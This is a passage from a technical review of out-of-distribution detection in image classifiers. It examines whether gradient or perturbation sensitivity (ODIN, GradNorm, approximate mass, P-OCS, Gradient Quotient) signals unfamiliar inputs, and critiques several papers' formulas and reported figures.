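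*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that a score based only on how consistent a network's outputs remain under noise detected house numbers (SVHN) with an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 89.0% for the softmax score, and did better in 39 of 42 runs. The paper's theory had not predicted this. Like the scatter measured by Stoica and colleagues, the result concerns random changes, so it does not repeat the comparison of gradient norms at equal scores, on which ODIN and PRO disagree.

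## Whether sensitivity can be read as unfamiliarity

PRO and the noise test of Stoica and colleagues both treat a strong response as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, while ODIN's step helps only if familiar inputs respond more. The inference "this input reacts strongly, so it is unfamiliar" can't be judged until five things are fixed:

- the output whose change counts as the reaction
- the perturbation
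- the size of the perturbation
- the unfamiliar inputs used for comparison
- the trained network, including how long it was trained

Changing any one of them can reverse the conclusion.

### Output, perturbation and size

Changing the temperature or the loss can reverse which inputs respond more. GradNorm uses the weight gradient of a loss that measures how far the class probabilities are from uniform. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* reports that this gradient is larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With the ordinary classification loss, using the predicted class as the label, the paper finds that familiar images have smaller gradients.

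The algebra explains the reversal. For either loss, the sum of the absolute slopes is

‖φ‖₁ · Σ_c |p_c − t_c|

where φ is the feature vector that enters the last layer, p_c is the probability of class c and t_c is its target. The target is 1/N for every class in the first loss. In the second it is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. Suppose two images have equal ‖φ‖₁ and ten classes, and each image's nine lower probabilities are equal:

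| Image | Softmax score | Sum with uniform target | Sum with predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99 | 1.78 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The familiar image responds more by the first measure and far less by the second, although both measures use the same network, image and weights.

Changing the type of perturbation can also reverse the order, since the image that reacts more to noise may gain less from the confidence-raising step. Changing the perturbation's size can reverse it too. A small step made Kamoi and Kobayashi's house-number images look more familiar, but a larger one overshot and made them look less familiar.

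### Approximate mass

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, take a small input gradient as a mark of familiarity. They reinterpret a classifier's logits as a probability density over images:

p(x) = (1/Z) · Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Nobody can compute it for a real network, but it disappears when one differentiates log p(x) with respect to the image. Their score, which they call approximate mass, is

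s(x) = −‖∇ₓ log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))‖₂

A higher value counts as more familiar. The reasoning is that a point can have high density but lie in such a tiny region of high density that samples almost never fall near it. The density should then change rapidly around the point, which gives it a large gradient.

This reasoning fails for a simple distribution of 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient of the log density at x has length ‖x‖₂, which is about 55 for a typical sample and 0 at the centre. Approximate mass therefore ranks the centre as the most familiar point, even though almost no samples fall near it.

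A second problem for ordinary classifiers is that approximate mass can change when the softmax probabilities and their slopes don't. As *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) also points out, adding the same amount to every logit leaves those probabilities and slopes unchanged, even if the amount varies from image to image. An amount that varies can still change approximate mass. Suppose each input is a single number x, and the slope of the log-sum-exp is 1 at a familiar input and 3 at an unfamiliar one. Adding −3x to every logit changes these slopes to −2 and 0. The familiar input now has the larger gradient, but the classifier's probabilities and ODIN's response haven't changed. Training on class labels alone therefore doesn't determine which group has the higher approximate mass.

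Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom by training the density as well. Their model, JEM, is a Wide ResNet that learns to classify and, at the same time, to have a higher log-sum-exp on real images than on images generated from its own density. It classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared it with IGEBM, an earlier model of the same general kind, and with two versions of Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density. All four were trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of approximate mass was:

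| Unfamiliar set | Glow | Glow with class labels | IGEBM | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 95% | 47% | 84% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46% | 52% | 55% | 82% |
| CelebA (faces) | 29% | 59% | 66% | 79% |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 27% | 1% | 65% | 78% |
| Uniform noise | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Constant image | – | – | 0% | 75% |

For JEM, a small gradient indicated familiarity on every set. Over the first four sets, approximate mass averaged 80.5%, compared with 68.5% for the density. JEM's plain softmax score was slightly higher, at 82.5%.

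The results in the other columns depend heavily on the comparison group. In the Glow model without class labels, house numbers nearly always had larger gradients than CIFAR-10 images, but faces usually had smaller ones. In IGEBM, uniform noise almost always had larger gradients than CIFAR-10 images, but the constant image (every value 0) had a smaller gradient than essentially all of them, which is the same failure that occurs at the centre of the normal distribution.

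### A reversal during training

Chali, Kucher and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Normalizing Flows with the Approximate Mass for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, saw the order reverse within a single training run. They trained RealNVP, another generative model with an exact density, on CIFAR-10 and compared its gradients on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, after every pass through the training data. The gradients were larger on SVHN after 60 passes but larger on CIFAR-10 after 100.

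They explain this by writing the gradient of the log density as a ratio:

‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖₂ = ‖∇ₓ p(x)‖₂ / p(x)

Training raises p(x) at the training images, which on its own would make the ratio smaller. But if the density forms narrow peaks there, its slope can grow faster than its height, which increases the ratio. Chali and colleagues regard this as overfitting that can't be detected from the density alone. To counter it, they add the gradient norm to the training loss as a penalty.

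Treating large gradients as a sign of unfamiliarity gave an AUROC of 0.08% on SVHN with ordinary training and 96.9% with the penalty. The ordinary model's gradients still distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but in the opposite direction. Treating small gradients as the sign of unfamiliarity gives an AUROC of 99.92%, higher than the penalised model's.

Without unfamiliar examples, though, nobody could know which direction to use. The same ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, gave 97.7% against MNIST digits in the expected direction. (The paper's text describes both orders as reversed, which doesn't fit that figure.) The penalty doesn't guarantee the direction either. Chali and colleagues trained penalised models on one digit at a time and tested each against the other nine. The AUROC was 96.9% for the model trained on zeros but 6.4% for the one trained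 on ones, so ones usually had larger gradients than the digits that model had never seen.

### Feature drift and parameter gradients

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, November 2025) treats large movements of an image's features as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The method takes the features just before the logits and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features of familiar images vary most. The remaining directions, at right angles to these, form the orthogonal complement, and Huang and colleagues report that unfamiliar images vary more there.

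Their method, P-OCS, subtracts the average familiar feature vector and then perturbs only the part of the vector z that lies in the complement:

z′ = Pz + U⊥ A U⊥ᵀ z

P keeps the part along the main directions, the columns of U⊥ span the remaining directions, and A is a random matrix that partly rotates and rescales the part along those remaining directions. The score is the distance moved, ‖z′ − z‖₂, summed over the steps if there are several.

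This distance says little about how the network responds, because the network doesn't process the perturbed features. Subtracting z from both sides gives

z′ − z = U⊥ (A − I) U⊥ᵀ z

so the movement depends only on the part of z already in the complement. If A shrinks that part by 10%, an image whose part has length 3 moves by 0.3 and one whose part has length 1 moves by 0.1. The score is therefore closer to a randomised distance from the main directions than to a sensitivity. It may still be a good detector, since distance in feature space can be informative without any perturbation.

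The reported results are hard to use as evidence that the perturbation helps. On photographs of skin diseases, one step gave an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%, compared with 99.77% and 42.04% with no steps. But with no steps the sum is empty and every image scores zero, so the no-step figures must come from some other score. They are also incompatible with each other. If 42% of unfamiliar images score above the lowest 5% of familiar ones, the AUROC can be at most about 98%.

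Researchers have also interpreted parameter gradients in opposite ways. GradNorm treats large gradients as a sign of familiarity. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) compute gradients using a label that combines several classes, and treat large ones as a sign of unfamiliarity because the network would have to change a lot to represent the input.

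*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes GradNorm as an input-gradient score. Its description also differs from GradNorm's own definition in the norm (the 2-norm instead of the 1-norm), the target and the direction, so a detector implemented from it would not measure what GradNorm measures. The description is closer to the variant with the predicted class as target, which performed much worse in the GradNorm paper's tests.

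### Training the pattern into a network

Jevnisek and Avidan tried to make a network behave as ODIN requires. During training, they add a term called the Gradient Quotient to the usual cross-entropy loss, L_CE:

L = L_CE + λ · ‖∇ₓS_y‖₁ / Σ_{j≠y} ‖∇ₓS_j‖₁

S_y is the probability of the true class, and the S_j are the probabilities of the other classes. The stated aim is to make the true class's gradient larger than the others. But training minimises L, and with a positive λ that makes the quotient smaller, which is the opposite of the aim. Either the printed formula lacks a minus sign (or has the fraction upside down), or the actual training differed from the description.

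The quotient also can't exceed 1. The class probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the true class's gradient is minus the sum of the others. Its norm is therefore at most the sum of their norms. With two classes, the quotient is always exactly 1, so training can't change it. Jevnisek and Avidan set λ to 0.000001, so the term could change the loss by at most a millionth. Raising λ in tenfold steps up to 0.1 changed AUROC by less than half a percentage point.

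Their derivation starts from a threshold on the gain, which they mistake for ODIN's rule. Under that threshold, an image counts as familiar if its gradient is large. But the quotient compares classes within one image, so multiplying all the gradients by ten leaves it unchanged, and it doesn't directly reward large gradients on familiar images.

The extra term still changed the trained networks. Jevnisek and Avidan plot the distribution of ‖∇ₓ log S‖₁ for CIFAR-10 and five unfamiliar sets. With ordinary training, CIFAR-10 images already had larger norms than the unfamiliar images, in line with Liang and colleagues' first observation. With the extra term, the CIFAR-10 distribution widened and reached much larger values, while four of the five unfamiliar distributions barely changed. The density axis is logarithmic, so even a few images with very large norms stand out. Logit gaps also grew for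 CIFAR-10 images but not for unfamiliar ones.

The effect on detection was mixed. These are ODIN's averages over ten unfamiliar sets, without and with the extra term:

| Familiar set | Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simplified ResNet | 90.5% → 91.9% | 36.6% → 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 89.1% → 93.6% | 27.8% → 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 89.0% → 89.1% | 35.3% → 27.6% |
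| CIFAR-100 | Simplified ResNet | 83.7% → 83.5% | 55.8% → 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 86.0% → 86.9% | 63.4% → 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 84.5% → 82.0% | 59.8% → 58.2% |

FPR95 improved in five of the six cases, but AUROC rose by more than two points in only one and fell by more than two in another. The extra term is small and changing its weight had little effect, so ordinary variation between training runs might account for some of these differences.

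If the term did cause the wider distribution, the response depends on the model's particular weights as well as the image. It would then reflect more than familiarity, because an image's familiarity depends on the image and the distribution of the training data, and neither changed when the loss did. RealNVP's reversal is stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because there the architecture and the loss stayed the same too.

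Sensitivity could still be useful as a sign of familiarity. Jevnisek and Avidan computed their loss only on familiar images, and most of the change appeared on those images. If training regularly affects the slopes around familiar images more than elsewhere, the slopes hold some information about what the network was trained on. But familiar images could have steeper or flatter slopes, depending on the training.

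### Sensitivity as a calibrated statistic

The strongest case for using sensitivity as evidence of unfamiliarity relies on measuring what is normal for one network, rather than on a general rule. A tester fixes the network, the output, the perturbation and its size, then records the responses of familiar images held out of training and compares a new image with them. If 11 of 999 held-out images respond at least as strongly as the new one, its p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.2%. Flagging every image with a p-value of 5% or less wrongly flags about 5% of familiar images, regardless of why the network responds as it does.

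The comparison should use familiar images with similar starting scores, because the response is worth computing only if it adds information to the score. Without this matching, at T = 1, the test would flag a familiar image with a score of 0.7 mainly because it is less saturated than the rest.

Calibration can also work when it isn't known which group will respond more strongly. A two-sided test flags inputs whose responses fall within the lowest or highest 2.5% of familiar responses. In the ordinarily trained RealNVP, nearly all the house numbers would fall into the lower tail, so the test would flag them even though theory predicted the upper tail. Each tail has a stricter threshold than in a one-sided test, so the test can miss more unfamiliar inputs when the two groups overlap, as they usually do in classifiers. The calibration must also be redone whenever the network is retrained.

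Most inputs that respond unusually can still be familiar. Suppose 1 in 100 inputs is unfamiliar and a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches 60% of them. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 60 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 11% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. Estimating the 1 in 100 and the 60% requires data other than the familiar images, and the 60% can differ greatly between house numbers and handwritten digits.

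*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends an earlier proof that a test based on any single number computed from an input misses some changes of distribution, whatever threshold it uses. Suppose that familiar images with the same response include both animals and vehicles. If animals become more common and vehicles rarer at every level of response, while the number of images at each level stays the same, the responses are distributed exactly as before. A test based on the response therefore flags images from the old and new distributions equally often.

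The distributions in this proof contain the same images as the familiar data in different proportions, so the proof doesn't show that any real unfamiliar set goes undetected. But the same arithmetic applies to entirely new images. If their responses are distributed like those of the familiar images, a test that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images flags only 5% of the new ones.
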